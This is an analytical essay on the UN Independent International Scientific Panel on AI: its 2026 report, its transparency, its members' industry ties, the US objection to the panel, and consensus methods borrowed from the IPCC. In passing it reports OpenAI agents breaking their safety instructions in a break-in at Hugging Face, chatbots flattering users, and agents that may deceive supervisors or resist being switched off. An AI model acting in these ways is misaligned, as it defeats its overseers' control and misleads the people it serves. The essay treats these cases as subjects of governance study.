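The panel had about three months between its first meeting and its deadline. In that time it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones, or over four a week. Ressa said that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May. She told reporters that disagreements between nations had not been the hardest part, and that members from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions.

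The process was quick partly because the panel left some of the usual steps for later. Its published account mentions no outside review of the draft and describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". The panel announced that its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its website offers an executive summary of the July report in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French.

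The report contains a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa's phrase, "the minimum we all agree on", suggests a stricter test, which would have given each member something close to a veto. If broad agreement was enough, the others could overrule a few dissenters. The panel has not said how many, so a reader can't tell whether a given finding had the support of all 40 members or of 30.

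In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to define this threshold. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They want the panel to publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and handling minority views. They also want summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert comments.

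The panel does not seem to have met these requests. The founding resolution left it to write its own rules, but no published rules, consensus threshold or individual declarations of interest could be found by early October 2026. On 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their main complaints in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

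The UN AI panel's lack of published rules weakens the case for expert control. The panel may have sensible working rules, but a government that receives an unwelcome finding can't check whether the experts followed them. Defenders of the IPCC can point to a written procedure, even if they dislike what governments do with it. The AI Safety Report gives one person much more power, but outsiders can read a description of that power.

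### Risks alone, or opportunities as well

Unlike the AI Safety Report, the UN AI panel must assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The panel's July report discusses opportunities such as earlier detection of breast cancer and AI tools that help health workers in their own languages.

Many governments want that breadth. When the General Assembly appointed the members, China urged the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A health ministry that imports AI systems may find evidence about which ones work more useful than a long chapter on the risks of building frontier models.

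A broad report also has fewer experts for each subject. If the panel divided its 40 members evenly among the report's seven domains, each domain would have about six. A report on risks alone can draw its writers from fewer fields and go into more depth.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued for two separate tracks. The UN would run a broad assessment, closely involving member states, on a cycle that might last several years. This would build political support and let countries bring their own priorities. Independent scientists would continue to write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, which needed more speed and technical depth. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues feared that if one organisation ran both, the risk report would become slower, less focused and less independent.

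The UN adopted only part of this plan. Its panel has the broad scope of the plan's first track but the yearly deadline and expert control of the second. As a result, there are two expert-led reports that overlap on risk, and neither has the close government involvement that was supposed to win political support. Bengio leads both, so they are also less separate than proposed.

There is still reason to keep both the UN panel and the AI Safety Report. The report could continue if the General Assembly ended or changed the panel's mandate in 2027, and the panel would still have a mandate to assess risks if governments lost interest in the report. Two groups that weigh the same evidence separately can also expose each other's mistakes, provided they do not rely on the same few people.

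*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning, lead the work instead. The paper argues that existing bodies collect and summarise evidence, but nobody has the job of helping AI researchers form a consensus on policy. It recommends that the conference run pilot projects that draw on the IPCC's experience.

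Moving the work to NeurIPS would give experts more control than either existing body does, because governments would not even appoint them. NeurIPS already has the standing among AI researchers that a new UN panel has to earn. However, it would start with little claim to speak for countries that send few researchers to it. Large technology companies sponsor the conference and employ many of its presenters, so industry influence would remain a concern. The conference would also have to recruit more economists, lawyers and public health experts to cover the subjects in the UN panel's mandate.

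### Members who work for technology companies

When it announced the July report, the UN AI panel called its members "independent of any government, company or institution". That description is hard to reconcile with the panel's own list of members. Oweke counted four employees of American technology firms among them. Judging by the biographies on the list, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

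Others have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

None of this breaks the resolution. The only employer it excludes outright is the UN system, and the four company employees come from four different firms, within the limit of two per affiliation.

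There is a good argument for including people who work for AI companies. Ressa told reporters that the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Some knowledge of how companies train and test these systems is hard to get elsewhere. A panel made up only of academics might avoid an obvious conflict of interest but make more technical mistakes. The Oxford proposal would have limited people with industry jobs to its specialist groups, but the UN made company employees full members of its panel.

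The panel's main safeguard is each member's declaration that they will not seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source. Members have the status of UN experts on mission, which the UN gives to people who work for it without joining its staff. They are also accountable for their conduct under UN regulations. A member employed by Meta or Microsoft would have to refuse if the company told them to soften a passage in a report.

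The promise gives less protection against interests that can influence members without anyone instructing them. A researcher may own shares in an employer, hope for promotion there or have come to share its view of which risks are serious. Members' duty to disclose conflicts of interest covers some of this, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

Tucker and colleagues want individual, itemised declarations of interests for every member. They compare three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the most open of the three because the panel itself warns about the concentration of power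 in AI.

Tucker and colleagues are therefore asking the panel to be more open than the IPCC. The panel could lose useful people who refuse to publish details of their investments. But confidential declarations work only if someone reads them and acts on them, and the UN AI panel has not announced a committee like the IPCC's to do this. Tucker and colleagues ask for one, and for rules on when members must recuse themselves from work that affects their interests. They also stress that they have no evidence of capture by industry and do not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members.

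The AI Safety Report has a similar gap. Its rules require openness about contributors' interests but do not cover when a contributor must stand aside.

The September brief made recusal a practical matter. No member of the UN AI panel works for OpenAI, the company at the centre of the incident, but the panel includes employees of Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and of Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with it. Tucker and colleagues complain that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and gives too little weight to corporate liability. No available record shows whether company employees influenced that choice. If those employees had all stood aside, the panel would still have had 37 people to write the brief.

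## The case that a UN panel on AI oversteps or hides political choices

The case for expert control depends on two assumptions, that the UN should have an AI panel and that experts can keep science apart from politics. The US government denies that AI governance is the UN's business. Several scholars doubt that any expert panel can keep its findings free of political choices. American officials worry that the UN will hold back the companies building frontier AI, while scholars who have criticised the panel's July 2026 report think it is too lenient with them.

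### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but six months later the United States asked for a vote on the Secretary-General's list of members. Its delegate, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

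In the same speech, she said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that Washington would instead support "like-minded nations" that develop AI in line with shared values (AP, 2026).

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which objected to the Russian member. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The vote showed how isolated Washington was, but it wasn't a worldwide endorsement of the panel, because the other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

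Uruguay's delegate, replying for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, and she too appealed to sovereignty. In its published statement, the Group of 77 (2026) asks for international frameworks on AI that uphold "national sovereignty, equity, and transparency", and says that impartial scientific advice will help developing countries gain "technological autonomy". A country that imports all its AI systems may well feel that foreign companies limit its choices more than a UN report could.

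Cyprus's delegate spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea. She told the new members that their scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the panel's legitimacy. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. No such document had appeared by early October 2026.

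### Objecting to the UN or to this panel

The American speech combined complaints about the UN's role in AI with complaints about how the UN had set up this panel, and the two kinds of complaint need different answers.

| American complaint | What it is aimed at | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The UN should keep to its core missions | Any UN role in governing AI | Nothing the panel could do |
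| The UN should not dictate AI governance | Binding international rules | The panel's lack of power to make rules |
| Authoritarian governments may influence the panel | Any body in which those governments have a say | Findings that such governments would dislike |
| The UN chose the members in a non-transparent way | This panel's selection process | Publishing how reviewers weighed the candidates |

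The complaint about selection has some substance, because the UN published its criteria but not their weights. But more openness probably wouldn't have changed the American vote. In September 2025, months before the UN announced any names, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi eight days after the vote, AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

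The United States is open to some UN involvement in AI. The day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes him hoping that the UN could play "a constructive role" in it. The UN would then have a limited task under an existing treaty, on a project led by the United States. Trump did not endorse a general UN role in deciding how countries govern AI.

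The objection is also recent. In March 2024 the United States proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI, which more than 100 countries co-sponsored. *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024) called the resolution a historic step towards "clear international norms". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the US position of September 2025 with those of both the Biden administration and Trump's first term. The US position could change again, so a panel that wants American support later has a reason to avoid confirming the current administration's suspicions.

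The US delegate warned of regimes that want "controlled surveillance societies". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has two Chinese members and one Russian, but its July report warns that AI-powered surveillance lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. It also cites a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. Governments that control their media had no reason to want that sentence included, but it names none of them, so the members may still have held back from a more pointed one.

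### Whether a panel without powers can overstep

The American argument looks legally weak. The UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation, including in economic and social fields. It also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but a report nobody has to obey is hard to describe as intervention. The Assembly created UNSCEAR, its radiation committee, in 1955, when nuclear technology was at least as important to great-power rivalry as AI is now.

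A sovereignty objection can be reasonable even when no law has been broken, because wording from a non-binding text can end up in binding law. In 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, revised the definition of an AI system in its non-binding recommendation on AI. The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words. The United States had a say in the OECD's wording as a member, but it had no say in the text of the UN panel's report, and in February the Assembly outvoted it by a very wide margin.

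Some of the panel's supporters also want it to do more than report evidence. Spain led the negotiations on the founding resolution with Costa Rica, and after the vote its delegate said that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June, the Group of 77 asked whether the July report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations" and how the panel would approach technology transfer and barriers created by intellectual property. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated transcript, the EU's delegate asked how the panel would say so "without overstepping its mandate" when its findings clearly called for a governance response.

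The July report does little to reassure a government that shares Washington's views. Its account of the panel's role starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for cross-border risks on this scale, a premise Washington disputes. It later calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between frontier AI developers, governments and scientists. The panel also says it is ready to take on new tasks set by member states.

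None of this gives the panel power over an American company. For that, the Assembly would have to widen the panel's mandate, and governments would have to negotiate and accept any binding rules. But the United States has a fair point that the panel's first report argued for a larger UN role as well as describing the evidence.

### Why scholars doubt that science can be neutral

The UN panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio defends that description by separating truth from preferences. Scholars who study science in politics reply that preferences enter an assessment before anyone looks at the evidence, because someone has to decide what counts as a problem and whose losses to measure.

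The political scientist Silke Beck made this criticism of the IPCC in a 2011 article on what she called the linear model of expertise, in which scientists settle the facts first and policy follows from them. This model gives people who dislike a policy an incentive to attack the science, since they have no other accepted way to object. The geographer Mike Hulme argued in *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009) that people can accept the same climate science and still disagree, because they value different things and fear different risks. More evidence will not settle such disagreements.

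In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes research without regard to its use, and a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action. An honest broker sets out a range of options and their likely effects so that officials can choose according to their own values. Pielke objected most to experts who act as advocates while claiming only to report the science, but he did not mind open advocacy.

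De Pryck gives an example of how framing shaped the IPCC's work. Natural scientists long dominated the panel and treated climate change mainly as a technical problem. The IPCC did not seriously address adaptation to a changing climate until its third report in 2001, after scientists from the Global South had pressed it to do so. The earlier reports could be accurate about warming and still neglect the subject that mattered most to poor countries.

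De Pryck also argues that the IPCC's claim to be "policy-neutral" sends a political message. By limiting the debate to scientists and states, she says, the panel implies that a technocratic elite can go on managing the climate crisis. This is harder to test than her point about adaptation because it is an interpretation of how the public understands the IPCC, and many readers may have taken no such message from its reports.

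### The assumption that AI should spread

Two critics applied this kind of argument to the UN panel within three weeks of its July report. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN treats the global spread of AI as inevitable and necessary. The panel promises a "balanced analysis", without undue optimism or pessimism. McNeil replies that deciding what counts as an opportunity is already political, however carefully the panel then weighs the evidence.

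McNeil's main example is infrastructure. The report warns that a few firms and countries control frontier AI, and it recommends that other countries invest in computing and attract private capital. But a country could pay a domestic firm to build a data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so it would have more AI without much more control over it. On his reading, the panel treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and never asks who should control that economy.

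The report's language supports part of this criticism. It describes AI adoption in the global South as "lagging far behind" the North, which makes sense only if every country should be heading the same way. Its advice on closing the gap covers energy supplies, data centre sites, training and access to models, but doesn't examine what a country would gain or lose by waiting five years.

The panel's own evidence makes waiting a serious option. In the lowest forecasts it cites, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in others gross domestic product is 5% to 7% higher. Most of the research comes from rich countries, and the panel says that policy based on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. A finance minister in one of those places could read this and decide to spend the money on rural clinics instead.

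McNeil overstates some of his case. He writes that the panel advocates "rapid" diffusion, but the report says that where skills, data and institutions are missing, access to AI has produced limited, uneven or harmful results. It warns against using AI in high-stakes settings without testing it in the local language, and notes that machine translation into Tigrinya turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". He also presents a global AI fund as the panel's proposed response to dependence, but the report attributes that proposal to the UN Secretary-General and says only that such financing "may help".

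McNeil complains that the panel fails to recommend redistributing control over AI, but its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The panel could still have compared ways of sharing control, such as public ownership of computing, without choosing one. McNeil credits the panel with confronting the economics of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did. His evidence shows that the report is incomplete, but he doesn't identify any false finding about concentration.

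### A definition of AI without designers

The other critic, Eryk Salvaggio, focuses on how the report defines its subject. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the report's definition with three earlier ones.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Whether someone designed the system |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
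| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | No mention |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN AI panel, 2026 | No mention | No mention |

Salvaggio quotes the panel accurately. Page 11 of the report describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and "infer from inputs how to generate outputs", and says that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data". The passage doesn't mention developers, or any person or company that sets an objective.

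Salvaggio argues that the report's definition matters because countries without their own AI researchers may use the report as their main reference. If the definition leaves out the people who build AI, laws based on it may fail to hold them responsible. His best example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. According to the report, chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this tendency by rewarding answers that people rated highly during training, and that executives then released the chatbots.

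Here the framing comes close to making a finding wrong. The panel's sentence attributes a purpose to chatbots without offering evidence that they have one. The same sentence also contains a better explanation, that people prefer responses that agree with them. A regulator might fund research into what chatbots want after accepting the first explanation, or ask companies what their training rewards after accepting the second.

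Salvaggio goes too far when he says that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The report says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and, on page 38, that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". Salvaggio quotes that last statement but argues that the rest of the report undermines it. He also says that the report mentions copyright claims only as an obstacle to building AI capacity. It does list "legal clarity on copyrighted training data" among the conditions for attracting investment, but elsewhere it asks how copyright law should adapt.

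The panel may have avoided calling objectives "human-defined" because many researchers worry about systems that pursue aims nobody chose, and a definition that required human-defined objectives could exclude those systems. That would not explain why the panel left out developers. It could have written that companies build, train and deploy these systems without claiming that the companies intended everything the systems do. In its September brief, the panel came closer to this by tracing the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents to current training methods.

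### Policy advice in a non-prescriptive report

The July report also gives more policy advice than its mandate suggests. It says "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems that persuade and manipulate. It also says companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It argues that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health care and would not protect adults.

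That argument might persuade a government considering such a ban, but it is an argument against a policy. Whether the loss to education outweighs the protection of children depends on values as well as evidence. Pielke's honest broker would have compared a ban with age checks, company liability and restrictions on particular features, and said who was likely to benefit or suffer under each.

The panel showed elsewhere that it can work this way. Its report compares four ways of releasing an AI model, from fully proprietary to fully open development, by how much control outsiders gain and how far the developer can still prevent misuse. Openness gives outsiders more control but leaves the developer almost unable to stop misuse. The panel doesn't choose between the four, so governments can use the comparison whether they worry most about depending on foreign companies or about cyberattacks.

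### Stating the choices openly

The panel could treat its other assumptions the same way by making its advice conditional. It could say, for example, that a country that wants wider use of AI in its clinics will need reliable translation and staff to follow up on diagnoses. A government that doesn't want wider use could then ignore the advice and still trust the facts.

A sentence disclosing the panel's assumptions would answer part of McNeil's criticism, because readers could see those assumptions and reject them. He would still want the UN to consider who controls AI infrastructure, which disclosure would not address. Answering Salvaggio's complaint would require changing the definition.

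Stating values openly can also cause trouble. In Berlin in 2014, some governments called emission cuts prescriptive, although the cuts were conditional in this way, describing what a 2°C target would involve without telling anyone to adopt it. The UN panel's members have more freedom to state values openly, because no government approves their text. They would still have to agree on which assumptions to list, and 40 people may find that harder than agreeing on benchmark scores.

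Announcing the panel's political values would probably not satisfy the United States, because American officials could cite them as proof that it had gone beyond science. The panel would do better with them by removing political claims that its findings don't need, starting with the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this kind. The evidence on chips, languages and chatbots doesn't depend on that premise.

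## Whether seeking consensus strengthens or weakens an assessment

"Consensus" can mean several kinds of agreement, so a sentence that passes under one definition may fail under another. The UN AI panel's July 2026 report has been described both as a "broad consensus" and as the minimum that all the panel's members accept, which imply different rules. The table shows what four common rules would require of a 40-member panel.

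| Rule | What it takes to adopt a sentence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 40 say that they agree | One member can veto it |
| Absence of objection | Nobody objects, though some may have doubts or no opinion | Silence can pass for support |
| Broad agreement | Most members agree and the rest accept the result | Readers often can't tell how many disagreed |
| Majority vote | At least 21 vote in favour | Up to 19 may think the sentence is wrong |

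Unanimity gets harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each member of a 40-person panel has a 5% chance of rejecting a given sentence, independently of the others. All 40 would accept it only about 13% of the time, but at least 32 would accept it more than 99.9% of the time. Real experts influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain why a large panel that insists on unanimity tends to write cautious sentences.

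Diplomats usually use "consensus" to mean that no one objects. Governments approve IPCC text this way, and the General Assembly created the UN AI panel this way. A later American speech against the panel showed how much disagreement can exist even when no one objects.

Assessors can record dissent in several ways. A range suits a dispute about a quantity, such as how much AI will add to economic growth, but doesn't show whether the experts are spread evenly across it or split into two camps. A confidence term indicates how far to rely on a finding, but not who doubts it. A footnote can attach a named objection to a particular sentence, as the AI Safety Report's rules allow members of its advisory panel to do. A minority statement, which gives dissenters room to set out their reasons, is the most informative option but also the easiest for a lobbyist to quote.

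### The IPCC's calibrated language

The IPCC began to standardise its terms for uncertainty between its second report in 1995 and its third in 2001. According to Beck and Siebenhüner's *Learning*, it introduced a framework for describing the state of knowledge and a numerical scale for degrees of confidence, and issued further guidance to authors in 2005. The current system comes from a guidance note that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for IPCC authors in 2010.

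Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge the agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. They use both judgements to choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Robust evidence with high agreement should produce high or very high confidence, but no formula sets the level, and authors have to use their judgement when, for example, most experts agree on the basis of very few studies.

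Confidence in this sense differs from probability, which the IPCC expresses on a separate likelihood scale. An author can have very high confidence that a coin is fair and still put the chance of heads at 50%.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
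| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2013, the IPCC called it "extremely likely", meaning a probability of at least 95%, that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The IPCC's probability ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means at least 66%, which leaves open the possibility that the true figure is 95%.

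Authors should normally use the likelihood scale only when they have high or very high confidence in the science. When confidence is lower, they should report the confidence level and explain what is missing. This stops them from attaching a precise-looking probability to a guess, but they still have to decide what to tell governments about a possible disaster that is poorly understood.

### What the consensus on sea level left out

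The IPCC faced that decision in its 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The models behind these figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to model it. The IPCC disclosed this in the summary, adding that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow grew in line with temperature. But the previous report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so readers who compared only the headline ranges could conclude that the worst case had become less serious.

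Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus*, a short 2007 article in *Science*, that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes, and that the numbers then became anchors in policymakers' minds. They thought outcomes that were less well understood and possibly more damaging got less attention as a result. They wanted assessors to give observations, evidence from past climates and theory as much weight as models, and reports to describe the range of views among their authors, especially disagreements that arose during writing.

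The article argues from one prominent case, so it can't show how often consensus has this effect. The IPCC's later reports support it on this case, however. The 2013 report included a contribution from faster ice flow and projected a sea-level rise of 26 to 82 centimetres by the last two decades of the century. In 2021 the IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It marked the statement as low confidence, which let it mention a danger it could not confirm.

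Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues concluded more broadly in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to underestimate change. They reviewed earlier comparisons of predictions with observations, including sea level and the loss of Arctic ice, and attributed the underestimates to scientists' professional norms. Researchers value restraint and scepticism, and they lose more standing for a dramatic prediction that fails than for a cautious one that turns out too low.

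Brysse and colleagues did not draw a random sample of predictions, and their explanation is hard to test separately from the pattern it explains. The record is also mixed, since Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2012 that sea level had risen about 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate, but that temperatures had closely followed its projections. A general bias towards caution among scientists would probably have affected both.

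The same caution could push a panel on AI in either direction. Members who want to avoid drama might leave out warnings of catastrophe, but also predictions of very rapid progress in medicine. Experts who work on safety may regard a strong warning as the cautious choice, since a false alarm would do less harm than a failure to warn.

Consensus can also limit how far a panel reforms its own procedures. Beck and Siebenhüner found that governments negotiating reforms of the IPCC after an outside review in 2010 settled on a "lowest common denominator" that everyone could accept.

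### How far AI experts disagree

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run consequences, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes that bad at 10% or more.

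The wording of questions had an even larger effect on forecasts of progress. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents did not have firm views. About 15% of the people invited took part in the survey, which ran in late 2023, before AI agents could do much unsupervised work.

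Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Their answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Only 21% of respondents to Field's survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. People may become more worried when they learn the arguments, or worried people may read more about safety. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations, and 111 people are too few to represent the field.

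The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring the two sides together. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, and had them exchange arguments for eight weeks in 2023. Over that time, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

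The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is larger than the typical gap between experts. Still, the gap suggests that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding. Part of it was about timing, since both groups saw a substantial chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

In 2025 the institute started a standing panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked members what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The experts apparently thought they might still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI had advanced.

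Economists have done more to identify where they disagree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters on how AI will affect American productivity. The median economist expected annual productivity growth of 1.2% in the five years to 2030, and 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when respondents assumed the same pace of AI progress. They still disagreed about how quickly firms and labour markets would absorb the technology.

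### Facts, politics and values

Some of these disputes are about facts that experiments can help establish, such as whether a training method reliably stops an agent from deceiving its supervisors. Others are about how people and governments will behave. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the AI Safety Report, says that views on severe risks often differ because experts expect society to take different steps to limit them. Two researchers could agree on everything about a model and still disagree about the risk because only one of them trusts regulators to act in time.

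People who agree on the facts can still disagree about values, as Mike Hulme argued about climate change. Suppose two health ministers accept that a new kind of AI system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a good chance of speeding up cancer research. One may want to delay it and the other to release it, because they give different weight to future patients and to people who would bear the risk without benefiting. A panel can help the ministers by keeping its estimate of the risk separate from any judgement about whether 1% is too high.

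Surveys often mix the two kinds of dispute. A respondent who agrees that researchers "should be concerned" about catastrophic risk may think disaster is fairly likely, or very unlikely but terrible enough to deserve attention. Grace and colleagues' question about extremely bad outcomes is closer to a factual one, although respondents still had to decide what counts as extremely bad.

### Wording a claim about loss of control

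Loss of control is a good test of calibrated language because experts agree on some parts of the problem and disagree widely on others. In its September 2026 brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition covers both an agent that an engineer shuts down after three days and one that nobody can ever shut down. A panel using the IPCC's vocabulary would need to split the subject into separate claims, perhaps as follows.

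| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI agents have broken their safety instructions | Robust | High | Very high |
| No current method can guarantee control of highly autonomous agents | Medium | High | High |
| Agents will become harder to control as they become more capable | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Loss of control will cause a permanent global catastrophe by 2100 | Limited | Low | Low |

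The grades are illustrative, and experts could reasonably dispute them. The evidence for the top row includes laboratory tests and the Hugging Face break-in, though researchers may still argue about whether an agent "knowingly" broke a rule. The bottom row has no past cases to count, and the arguments for it depend on systems that don't exist yet.

Under the IPCC's rules, authors should not add a likelihood term to the last claim, because confidence in it is low, and current research would give them little basis for one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that studies of catastrophic AI risk mostly express uncertainty by describing scenarios. Researchers have few ways to assign probabilities to these scenarios or to compare them. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways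 its parts can fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system can fail in an open environment.

The panel could instead borrow the form the IPCC used for ice sheets. It might write that a permanent loss of control cannot be ruled out this century (low confidence), and that informed estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe run from about 0.1% to 20% or more. It could add that the estimates differ mainly because experts disagree about how soon very capable agents will arrive and whether safeguards will keep up. A minister reading this would learn how little the experts know and what they would need to find out.

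Suppose the members wanted a single sentence that everyone could sign. They might call such a catastrophe "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale covers everything from 0 to 33%. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could accept that word, the sceptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, but it would hide a difference of more than 160 times. Reporting a midpoint of about 10% would be worse, because neither group holds that view.

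The sentence would also hide the agreement in the upper rows of the table. A government doesn't need to know the chance of a catastrophe in 2100 to require companies to report agents that break their safety instructions. If a panel reports only an overall verdict on loss of control, officials may think the whole subject is in dispute and put off measures that nearly every expert would consider sensible.

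### Whether stating agreement changes beliefs

The case for consensus is stronger when experts really agree. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) asked 1,104 Americans what share of climate scientists had concluded that people are causing climate change, then told most of them that it was 97%. Those who were told raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points on average, and their own beliefs about climate change moved slightly in the same direction. Van der Linden and colleagues called the perception of consensus a "gateway belief" that leads to others.

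The psychologist and law professor Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that people who had seen the message about the scientific consensus supported action on climate change hardly more than those who had not.

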